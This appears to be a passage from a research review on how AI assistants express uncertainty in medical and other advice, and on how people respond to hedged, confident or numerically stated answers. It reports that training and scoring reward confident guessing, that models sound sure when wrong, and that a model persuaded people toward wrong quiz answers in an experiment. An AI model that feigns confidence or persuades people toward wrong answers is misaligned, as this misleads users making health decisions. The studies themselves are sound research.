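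### Answers that point both ways

An assistant can give correct information and still leave the user unsure what to do. ChatGPT-5.5's reply to the dizzy user mixed self-care advice with reasons to call 911. It contained plenty of doubt, but the user had to work out which part applied to them.

Even careful readers disagree about what such answers recommend. In CARE-BENCH, Hua and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort each answer into one of four actions, and two people checked 120 of the results. One agreed with the model's label 95% of the time and the other 85%. The categories were hardest to tell apart when an answer combined questions, low-risk advice and a suggestion to see a clinician under certain conditions. The checkers had advantages over an ill person because they had written rules for the task and no symptoms of their own.

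Asking a question would express doubt more clearly, but without special instructions, the 11 models asked for more information in only 19% of the cases that called for it. Most often, they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead, which can end the conversation before the user mentions a symptom that would have changed the advice.

Models also differed widely in which errors they made. With a short instruction to be brief and safe, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend professional care in 5.5% of the cases that needed it, and recommended it in 56.9% of the cases that didn't need it, or didn't need it yet. For Gemini Pro the figures were 63.7% and 14.6%. In effect, GPT-5.5 applied a lower threshold for recommending care than Gemini Pro did.

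Instructions can change whether a model asks questions before it gives advice. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua and colleagues opened four cases with vague messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it." In 9 of 12 first replies, the three models gave self-care advice before learning anything more. The other three replies were to "chest hurt", and in those the models asked questions and listed warning signs straight away. The models showed much more doubt when a message sounded alarming than when it sounded harmless. After the researchers added an instruction to ask first about whatever would most affect the urgency, no first reply gave self-care advice before learning more. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply to the vomiting case, where the hidden problem was diabetes. Each case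 ran only once per model and condition, so these counts illustrate the behaviour but can't measure how common it is.

### How often assistants recommend a professional

If assistants rarely state doubt where it belongs, they might make up for it by recommending a professional. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about 19 mental health cases. They wrote each case as a clinician describing a patient, a carer describing a relative and a person describing themselves. About 95% of the answers to carers and people describing themselves advised consulting a professional, compared with 66% of the answers to clinicians.

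Disclaimers were much rarer. Only 11% of answers included a statement that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. Of the 41 models, 21 included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. In some of the more recent models, the rates of the two habits differ widely.

| Model | Advises a professional (answers to patients) | Includes a disclaimer (answers to patients) |
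|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 62% | 1% |

These rates probably overstate how often a reader would notice a recommendation. They were counted by a language model, which found advice to consult a professional in 85% of answers in a sample where human coders found it in 74%. The coders also often disagreed with each other, presumably because some readers take "your doctor may suggest" as a recommendation and others take it as a passing remark.

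Most of the cases described conditions serious enough to consider treating, so frequent referrals were appropriate. But when nearly every answer advises seeking professional help, usually without a time frame, people can't use that advice to judge how urgent their own problem is.

The audit also suggests that hedging depends on who is asking. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, models sometimes suggested adding an antipsychotic drug. They gave a dose in 80 of 211 mentions to clinicians, but in only 4 of 82 mentions to patients and carers. They were also more likely to tell patients and carers that doctors "sometimes" add such a drug. The medical facts were the same in each version, so the model's chance of being right can't have changed much. A patient who took the softer wording as doubt about the treatment would be misreading it.

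Automatic safety messages can be even less informative. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on a case in which a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. It displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions without laboratory results, but in none of the 16 with normal results added, even though those results have no bearing on the danger.

### Why training rewards assurance

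Developers usually train an assistant partly by having people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. They use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer confident answers to hedged ones and can't check which are right, the reward model will score confident answers higher, and the assistant will learn to sound sure.

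In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached confidence scores to answers and found that reward models tended to favour high scores regardless of how good the answer was. One of their remedies was to retrain the reward model on examples that paired high confidence with the better answer and low confidence with the worse one. Assistants trained with this reward model were better calibrated and performed about as well on other tasks.

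Grading by an answer key can have the same effect as human taste. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most popular tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model trained or selected for high scores will therefore learn to guess, as students do in a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for mistakes.

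"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and not answering earns 0. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with probability p of being right then scores p − 3(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive only when p is above 75%. The threshold for seeing a doctor involves the same kind of trade-off. The penalty for false reassurance could be much larger for an assistant that advises on chest pain than for one that advises on hay fever.

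### Rewarding honest confidence

A penalty like this teaches a model when to keep quiet, but not how to say that it is 60% sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. They set correctness to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and train the model with

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

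A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out gives 2pq − q², which is the same as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so the expected reward is highest when the assistant states the true probability. If p is 0.6, the reward for saying "60% sure" averages 0.36, while the reward for saying "100% sure" averages 0.20. Under plain right-or-wrong grading, both would average 0.60, so exaggerating would not lower the reward.

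The first term, p², rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It can't gain by giving an answer that is almost certain to be wrong and reporting low confidence in it.

The formula also gives a higher reward to a model that can tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. A model that is right 75% of the time and can't tell its answers apart should state 75% confidence every time, for an average reward of 0.5625. If it could tell that half of its answers were certain to be right and the other half had a 50% chance, and said so, its accuracy would still be 75%, but its average reward would be (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. Training can therefore encourage a model to look for signs that it may be wrong, but this helps only if such signs exist.

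In Damani and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training, which scores answers only as right or wrong, made calibration worse. The new reward improved it substantially without lowering accuracy. Calibration also improved on kinds of questions the model hadn't trained on.

When an assistant gives advice about care, training with a squared penalty can barely correct an error that would change someone's decision, while strongly correcting errors that may not affect it. Someone with a 2% threshold needs at least 98% confidence to justify staying at home, so the assistant must be able to tell 99% from 96%. But writing "99% sure" when the true figure is 96% adds a penalty of only 0.03², or 0.0009. Writing "60% sure" when the true figure is 80% adds 0.04, about 44 times as much, although both figures are far below 98%.

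A logarithmic penalty is much stricter near certainty, but it can again reward a deliberately wrong answer more than the model's best attempt. If the best answer has only a 10% chance of being right, the average reward is about −0.23, even when the model honestly states 10%. The model could get zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0%.

Correct answers are also harder to define for psychiatric cases than for maths problems, where a program can check the answer. The clinicians who rated the psychiatric cases disagreed with each other more than a third of the time. Training on a single official answer would teach the model to predict that answer, whether or not it was the best advice. A developer would also need to ask the model for the probability that the person needs care, not the probability that the diagnosis is correct.

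### Do the words match the model's own uncertainty?

Users mostly see confidence expressed in words rather than percentages. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) examined how sure models sound in the long reasoning that some write before a final answer. They scored the decisiveness of each step from 0 to 1 and compared it with estimates of the model's internal confidence. A step that sounds 0.9 sure when internal confidence is 0.6 gets a match score of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Overall scores for the reasoning models mostly fell between 0.64 and 0.78, so the typical gap was roughly a fifth to a third of the scale.

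How decisive a model's reasoning sounded was also a poor guide to how often the model was right. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 76% of a set of legal questions correctly, with an average decisiveness of 0.67. On a set of very hard expert questions, it answered only 6% correctly, but its decisiveness was 0.68.

Training on long examples of reasoning made a model sound less sure but barely changed its estimated internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained on two million such examples. On graduate-level science questions, decisiveness dropped from 0.96 to 0.58 because the new version hesitated and corrected itself more, while one estimate of its internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.91 to 0.93. A reader who took the cautious tone as a sign of the model's uncertainty would have been misled. Prompting the reasoning models to express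 their confidence faithfully made almost no difference on average.

These findings depend on how researchers estimate internal confidence. Decisiveness across whole pieces of reasoning correlated fairly well with estimates based on the probabilities of individual words (0.63), but barely with estimates based on how consistently a model continued the same line of thought (0.10). A model may have no single internal level of confidence for its words to match. The models were also open-weight, meaning anyone can download and inspect them, and none of the tasks was medical.

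Even if an assistant's stated confidence perfectly matched its internal confidence, it could still sound sure when it was wrong. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct options, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 86%, close to the 88% average probability it gave its chosen answers, but it was right only 38% of the time.

None of these training studies measured what users did. Leng, Damani and their colleagues scored models' answers, and Gani and colleagues used human ratings only to check their measure of decisiveness. Nobody has shown that training a model to state its confidence honestly leads more of the people who need a doctor to see one. Assuming so from the models' scores would be risky, because in a trial with 1,298 members of the public, people using assistants did far worse than the assistants alone.

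## Do people rely less on an answer that admits doubt?

An assistant's hedges would help only people who acted on them, even if it hedged just where it was likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested whether people do act on hedges, mostly with quizzes, puzzles and forecasts. They measured how often people agreed with an AI system, how accurate people's answers were, whether they checked the system's answers and how much they trusted it. None of the experiments below recorded whether anyone contacted a health professional.

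### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test on medical questions. Their sample was 404 people in the United States, after they excluded another 252 whose responses failed quality checks. Each participant answered eight yes/no questions that most laypeople wouldn't know the answers to and that popular search engines didn't answer directly. Participants could use any source they liked.

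The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The researchers had copied these answers, with minor changes, from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. They chose the questions so that four of the eight AI answers were wrong, so people who always agreed with the AI would score no better than if they had guessed.

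One of the three AI groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". The first-person group saw phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the impersonal group saw phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer was identical, so differences in length or polish can't explain the results.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Intention to use the system (1–5) |
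|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | | |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by about 6 points and raised accuracy by about 9. All four differences between the first two rows were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges changed agreement, accuracy and confidence in the same directions as first-person hedges did, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

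People who never saw the AI's answers still matched them 58.4% of the time (last row), so about 22 points of the agreement with unhedged answers came from relying on the AI. First-person hedges reduced that reliance by roughly a quarter.

People without AI were also slightly more accurate than any group that had it, and faster than the group that saw no hedges. These results are a poor guide to how today's assistants affect people, because the researchers deliberately picked an even mix of right and wrong AI answers.

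An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. When the AI was right, people who saw its unhedged answers were correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for people without AI. When the AI was wrong, they were correct only 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI.

| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
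|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

When hedged and unhedged answers are compared within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect. The first-person group did better overall partly because its members were also more careful with unhedged answers. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, they still answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, although with about 100 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

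Participants' written responses afterwards fit that explanation. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to limitations of the AI system, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. Van der Bles and colleagues' distinction between doubt about a fact and doubt about the source seems to matter to ordinary readers, and a few words can affect which kind they perceive.

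### Looking it up elsewhere

After each question, participants ticked the sources they had used for their final answer. In the first-person group, they reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the AI's hedged answers and 23.0% of its unhedged ones. This is the experiment's closest measure of seeking help elsewhere.

The study's task was quite different from deciding whether to seek care. The researchers chose general factual questions, and participants were not asking about their own symptoms. They spent about two minutes on each question, so the realistic alternative to trusting the AI was checking another web page. Someone who is ill might search and find a warning sign, or might find a reassuring forum post and delay calling a GP.

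The evidence for extra checking is also weaker than the 11-point difference suggests, because it relies on what people said they did. The software logged clicks on the AI's own links, and people clicked on no more of them when the answer was hedged (9.9%) than when it wasn't (14.3%). Overall use of internet searches also didn't differ reliably between the group that saw no hedges and the two groups that saw them.

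Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found a much stronger reaction in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They showed 25 people obscure questions about capital cities, along with only the opening words of an AI's reply. Participants chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when the opening expressed doubt, and to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty. These figures are so extreme partly because participants had only the wording to go on, and could choose to look an answer up without having to do it.

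People also relied on plain statements such as "The answer is..." nearly 90% of the time. They probably respond similarly to flat reassurance about a headache.

### Hedges in the right place

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, so hedged and unhedged answers differed only in the hedging. This makes the study a good test of the effect of the wording itself. It can't show how useful calibrated hedging is, because a hedged answer was as likely to be right as an unhedged one.

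We can make a rough estimate from their figures by assuming that people react to each hedge as the impersonal group did and that the AI is still right half the time. If it hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, people would be correct on (94.8 + 48.0)/2 = 71.4% of questions. They would be correct on 64.7% if it hedged at random and 58.0% if it hedged only its right answers. For first-person hedges, the three figures are 72.1%, 69.3% and 66.4%. Hedging mainly the wrong answers might help more than this in practice, because people could learn that a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

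Random hedging also gets worse as the AI gets better. A first-person hedge cost 3.0 points of accuracy on right answers and gained 8.4 points on wrong ones. If a share *a* of the AI's answers are right, the hedge helps on average only when

8.4 × (1 − a) > 3.0 × a

which means when the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges the limit is about 57%. GPT-5 got 83% of the medical exam questions right in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' test. The two sets of questions aren't comparable, but a developer who scattered hedges over the answers of a model that good might well make its users less accurate.

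*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested hedging directly. Its 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI model which puzzle piece to place. Most participants couldn't see the board, so they had to judge from the AI's message whether it had chosen the right piece. Participants then said what they would do next, such as accept the move or undo it. The AI was right in only 36% of cases.

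| What the AI's message contained | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Original message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges where the model reported more uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Adding well-placed hedges to the description cut acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 points and of right moves by only 5. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to hedge, and an assistant wouldn't have those answers.

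The last row is closer to what a developer could build. The researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its answer was spread over many pieces. On the moves in this study, that signal separated right from wrong no better than chance. Compared with the description alone, these hedges lowered acceptance of right moves by 18.5 points and of wrong moves by only about 7.

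The second row may show the most practical result. People accepted far fewer wrong moves when the AI gave a precise description, even though they rated its apparent confidence at about 86 out of 100 with or without one. They could compare the piece the AI described with the piece they had asked for. In the headache case, "I'm assuming it came on gradually" would give the reader something similar to check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar pattern in question answering. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

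### When the stated number is wrong

Confidence stated as a number seems easier to use than a phrase, and it helped in some experiments. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the system's confidence led people to follow more of its right suggestions and fewer of its wrong ones. Other effects are small. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their own decisions was about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

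People also follow an AI's stated confidence when it does not match the AI's accuracy. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and chose again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

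| Average stated confidence | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten points in the AI's confidence, in either direction, removed around 40% of the benefit. Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed anything wrong. Ratings of trust in the AI didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a questionnaire alone wouldn't have revealed the effect that was obvious in people's choices.

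In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback on practice questions. About three-quarters now recognised the bias. But they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, rejected more of its correct advice, and gained no more overall than people who hadn't been told.

Longer practice works better. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge over 50 rounds whether an AI was right, with its stated confidence as the only useful clue. Participants learned after each round whether they had judged correctly. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never really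 learned the pattern.

Li and Steyvers describe how people translate stated confidence with the formula

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

Here c is the confidence the AI states, v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. Someone who took every figure at face value would have b = 0 and w = 1. At the start, the averages were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, which means treating "50% sure" as about 65% and "30% sure" as about 50%. People varied a lot, but the average participant initially took the AI's doubt less seriously than it deserved.

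They corrected this by seeing the right answer after every round. People who ask health questions seldom get that feedback. Someone who stays at home with a headache and recovers can't tell whether "95% sure it's nothing" should have been 80%, and few people ask about enough headaches to learn how reliable such estimates are.

Early mistakes can also have lasting effects. In a longer version of their trivia game, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had an AI give five wrong answers in a confident tone during the first 20 rounds. Players' scores stayed lower in later rounds, even though the AI's wording now matched its accuracy. Each version had only 25 players, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

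### Calibrated numbers and real decisions

Most of these experiments measure whether people believe an answer. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, asked what people would do about a probability, which is closer to deciding whether to see a doctor. In one of their two experiments, 150 people read rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibrating the forecasting model reduced its expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but this alone did not bring people's decisions closer to the forecasts.

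Nizri and colleagues also corrected for how people weigh probabilities. According to prospect theory, a well-known account of decisions under risk, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. With the settings used in the study, people would weigh a stated 90% as if it were about 79%, and a stated 5% as if it were about 11%. The researchers adjusted the calibrated numbers in the opposite direction before showing them to people. Decisions then followed the forecasts more closely, both in this experiment and in one on loans, but trust ratings again didn't change.

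This correction would be risky in an assistant that gives health advice. By the same formula, the assistant would have to write "97% sure" for readers to treat the figure as 90%. Anyone who took the number literally would think their risk was 3% when it was 10%. If the threshold for seeking care is a risk of a few per cent, that error could keep someone at home who should get help. The same theory suggests a more honest option, which is to state the chance that something is wrong. If people overweight small probabilities, "there is a 5% chance that you need treatment" may prompt more action than "I'm 95% sure you're fine", though Nizri and colleagues didn't compare the two wordings.

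### More detail, more sources

An assistant's confidence can vary from one sentence to the next, but a single hedge covers the whole answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to mark doubt in specific parts of an answer. They adapted Kim and colleagues' design, using 192 people, eight hard medical questions, and answers from GPT-4o-mini that were wrong half the time. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

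Showing the AI's uncertainty in finer detail didn't make people more careful. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram left agreement unchanged, but people clicked a link on 31.8% of questions instead of 55.7%, and ran a web search on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. The single score lowered people's confidence in their own answers but had no clear effect on agreement or searching.

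Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no reliable differences. The uncertainty figures came from GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers kept them even when they were overconfident, so the figures may have given people little help in spotting mistakes. Participants were also warier from the start than those in Kim and colleagues' study, and people who already check a lot have less reason to respond to a hedge. Without any uncertainty information, they reported using their own internet searches for about half of the questions, compared with 19% in the earlier study. Nearly all had degrees, all had used chatbots before, and the page had a built-in search panel.

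Checking doesn't always find the mistake either. For that reason, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of this kind of research, separates attempted from successful verification. One of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions right.

Whether checking helps depends partly on the sources an assistant offers. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, paired "I'm not sure" with links that either supported the answer or had nothing to do with it. People opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. With the hedge, adoption fell from 60% to 50% when the link was irrelevant, and from 63% to 57% when it was relevant. The larger drop for irrelevant links would be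 good news if it held up, because people would be rejecting more of the badly supported answers, but the pilot had only six participants, who between them saw 60 answers in each combination. The drops therefore amount to six answers with irrelevant links and four with relevant ones, a difference of two answers.

The amount of doubt may matter too. In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) compared low, medium and high levels of expressed uncertainty in a word-association game. Medium uncertainty did best on every measure, regardless of how accurate the AI was. This is hard to reconcile with calibration, which means an inaccurate assistant should express more doubt than an accurate one.

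### Do hedges make people too doubtful?

A developer might worry that hedges will make people reject good answers and eventually stop using the assistant. Several of the experiments give some support to the first concern. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, impersonal hedges lowered people's accuracy by about 12 points when the AI's answer was right. Misplaced hedges lowered accuracy by more than that in the puzzle study, and underconfidence nearly halved the AI's benefit in the city task.

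How much this matters depends on what else people can rely on. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that overreliance is the worse error for community health workers, because a worker who rejects a correct answer still has her training, supervisors and peers. Someone alone at home with a headache has only their own guess and a search engine. In Kim and colleagues' quiz, people using a search engine did as well as the best AI group, but the AI was wrong half the time.

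It also depends on whether the advice is to stay at home or to see a GP. With the invented costs used earlier, rejecting correct advice to stay at home costs 100, and rejecting correct advice to see a GP costs 4,900. Doubt about a reassurance therefore does little harm even when the reassurance is right, while doubt about a referral can do much more. An assistant could express doubt about the diagnosis but not the referral, as in "I can't tell whether this is migraine, but see your GP this week." Kim and colleagues used yes/no answers, which didn't allow this distinction because the hedge applied to the whole answer.

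The evidence is mixed on whether hedges make people less willing to use a system. First-person hedges lowered people's stated intention to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91, and one participant called it "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges didn't lower that intention, and neither kind changed how competent and honest people thought the system was. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues also found that the people whose ratings developers use in training tend to rate text lower when it expresses uncertainty. A company that wants to keep its users could therefore be tempted to choose impersonal hedges, which did less to improve accuracy, or to remove hedges entirely.

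But people don't always use an assistant less when they think less of it. *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* (*Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction*) reports an online experiment in which 547 people discussed genetically modified food technology with a chatbot. When the chatbot expressed more uncertainty, people trusted its information less and saw the technology as riskier, but their conversations were longer and had more turns. If someone with chest pain reacted the same way, the extra questions might bring out an important symptom, or they might delay a necessary call for an ambulance.

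## Do fluent answers leave people surer than they should be?

A hedge can make people warier of an answer, and a confident or polished answer may make them surer than they have reason to be. The experiments below measured how sure people were, how they answered quiz questions, and what they said they would do. None recorded whether anyone contacted a doctor or a lawyer.

### Two mental shortcuts

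People often can't check what an adviser tells them, so they judge the adviser partly by how sure the adviser sounds. Price and Stone named this shortcut the confidence heuristic in 2004, after finding that people preferred an imaginary financial adviser who gave bold forecasts to one who gave moderate ones. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the same shortcut helps explain why AI models are persuasive.

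The shortcut works if people who know the answer sound surer than people who don't. Suppose half of the people you could ask know the answer. Those who know sound sure 90% of the time, and the others 30%. Someone who sounds sure then has a 75% chance of knowing. But if an adviser sounds sure 95% of the time whether or not they know, the chance is still 50% when they sound sure. The psychiatric chatbots described earlier were close to this, since they rated their confidence as high for nearly every answer, right or wrong.

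The second shortcut is to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. In 1999, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read. People judged the easier ones true more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether they were true. An assistant can write fluently about almost anything, so its fluency is also poor evidence that it is right.

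### What people think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answers. Some participants saw exam-style multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's internal confidence.

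The three models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores between 75% and 78%, where guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. Little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful reached these readers.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. With GPT-3.5, people's expected calibration error was about 0.29, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

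The choice of questions may have exaggerated this overestimation. The researchers included many questions that were difficult for the models, in order to cover a wide range of internal confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to more accurate answers could reasonably have expected better. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

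A second experiment varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. People gave higher estimates when the model wrote that it was sure and when it wrote more. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, short ones 24 to 34, and the briefest answers about nine, with no reasons given. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with the briefest answers (57%).

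Steyvers and colleagues also looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's estimates were better calibrated in those cases and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better one. Someone who doubts an answer about a headache can ask a doctor, so doubt may be more useful to them than it was in these experiments.

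Text that an AI didn't write can also leave people too sure. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports an experiment in which people judged whether claims were true. When they had material to help them but judged wrongly, their confidence still averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who read retrieved passages were surer than people who read a model's explanation.

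### Confident persuaders

Liu and colleagues compared AI models with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner argued for the right answer on about half of the questions and for the wrong answer on the rest.

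The table compares people's accuracy with how sure they said they were. For the two groups with partners, accuracy is the average of their scores on the two kinds of question.

| Quiz takers | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70% | 67% | −4 points |
| With a human partner | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| With Claude | 69% | 79% | +10 points |

Claude's good and bad advice roughly cancelled out, so people who chatted with it were about as accurate as people who worked alone, but 12 points more confident. Some of that difference may have come from spending longer on each question, because people who chatted with Claude had to wait two minutes before moving on, while people working alone had to wait only 20 seconds.

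People followed Claude more often than they followed human partners (67.5% against 59.9%), including when it argued for the wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%). Human partners used hedging words about 40% more often than the models did, but partners who hedged less were no more persuasive. Words such as "absolutely" and "completely" predicted whether people followed the advice, and Claude used more of them.

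This is weak evidence about wording, because the researchers didn't assign partners a writing style and counted words from a list without considering their context. The 40% figure is also a rate, and Claude wrote about 70 words per question while human partners wrote about 14, so a typical chat with Claude probably contained more hedging words overall. Kim and colleagues' experiment assigned hedges at random, so it is a better test of their effect.

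### Who finds out that the adviser was wrong?

Confident advisers can lose their advantage when people discover a mistake. In two experiments on courtroom testimony, Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar loss of credibility with Claude. After Claude argued for a wrong answer while the quiz taker remained at least 80% sure of the right one, people followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. These quiz takers could catch the error because they already had a firm view of the right answer, which people asking about an unfamiliar symptom usually don't have.

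People do get some feedback about health answers, but it may give many more of them a reason to trust a dangerous assistant than a far safer one. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 users need care. If an assistant reassures every user, 950 will recover and may conclude that it was right, and at most 50 will discover that it was wrong. If a safer assistant sends every user to a doctor, 950 will hear that they didn't need to come.

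### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who admits that they don't know what a symptom means has a reason to ask a professional. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know something. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

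In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult the AI declined 6% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. The rate also fell, from 35% to 1%, in another experiment where the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

One experiment also asked people how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

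Some participants in this experiment earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost money for declining. AI access still nearly doubled their confidence, from 37.7 to 73.5. At the average rates of right and wrong answers, people without AI would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions, and people with AI about 38 cents. The payments did make people with AI somewhat more careful, as they consulted it less often and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%.

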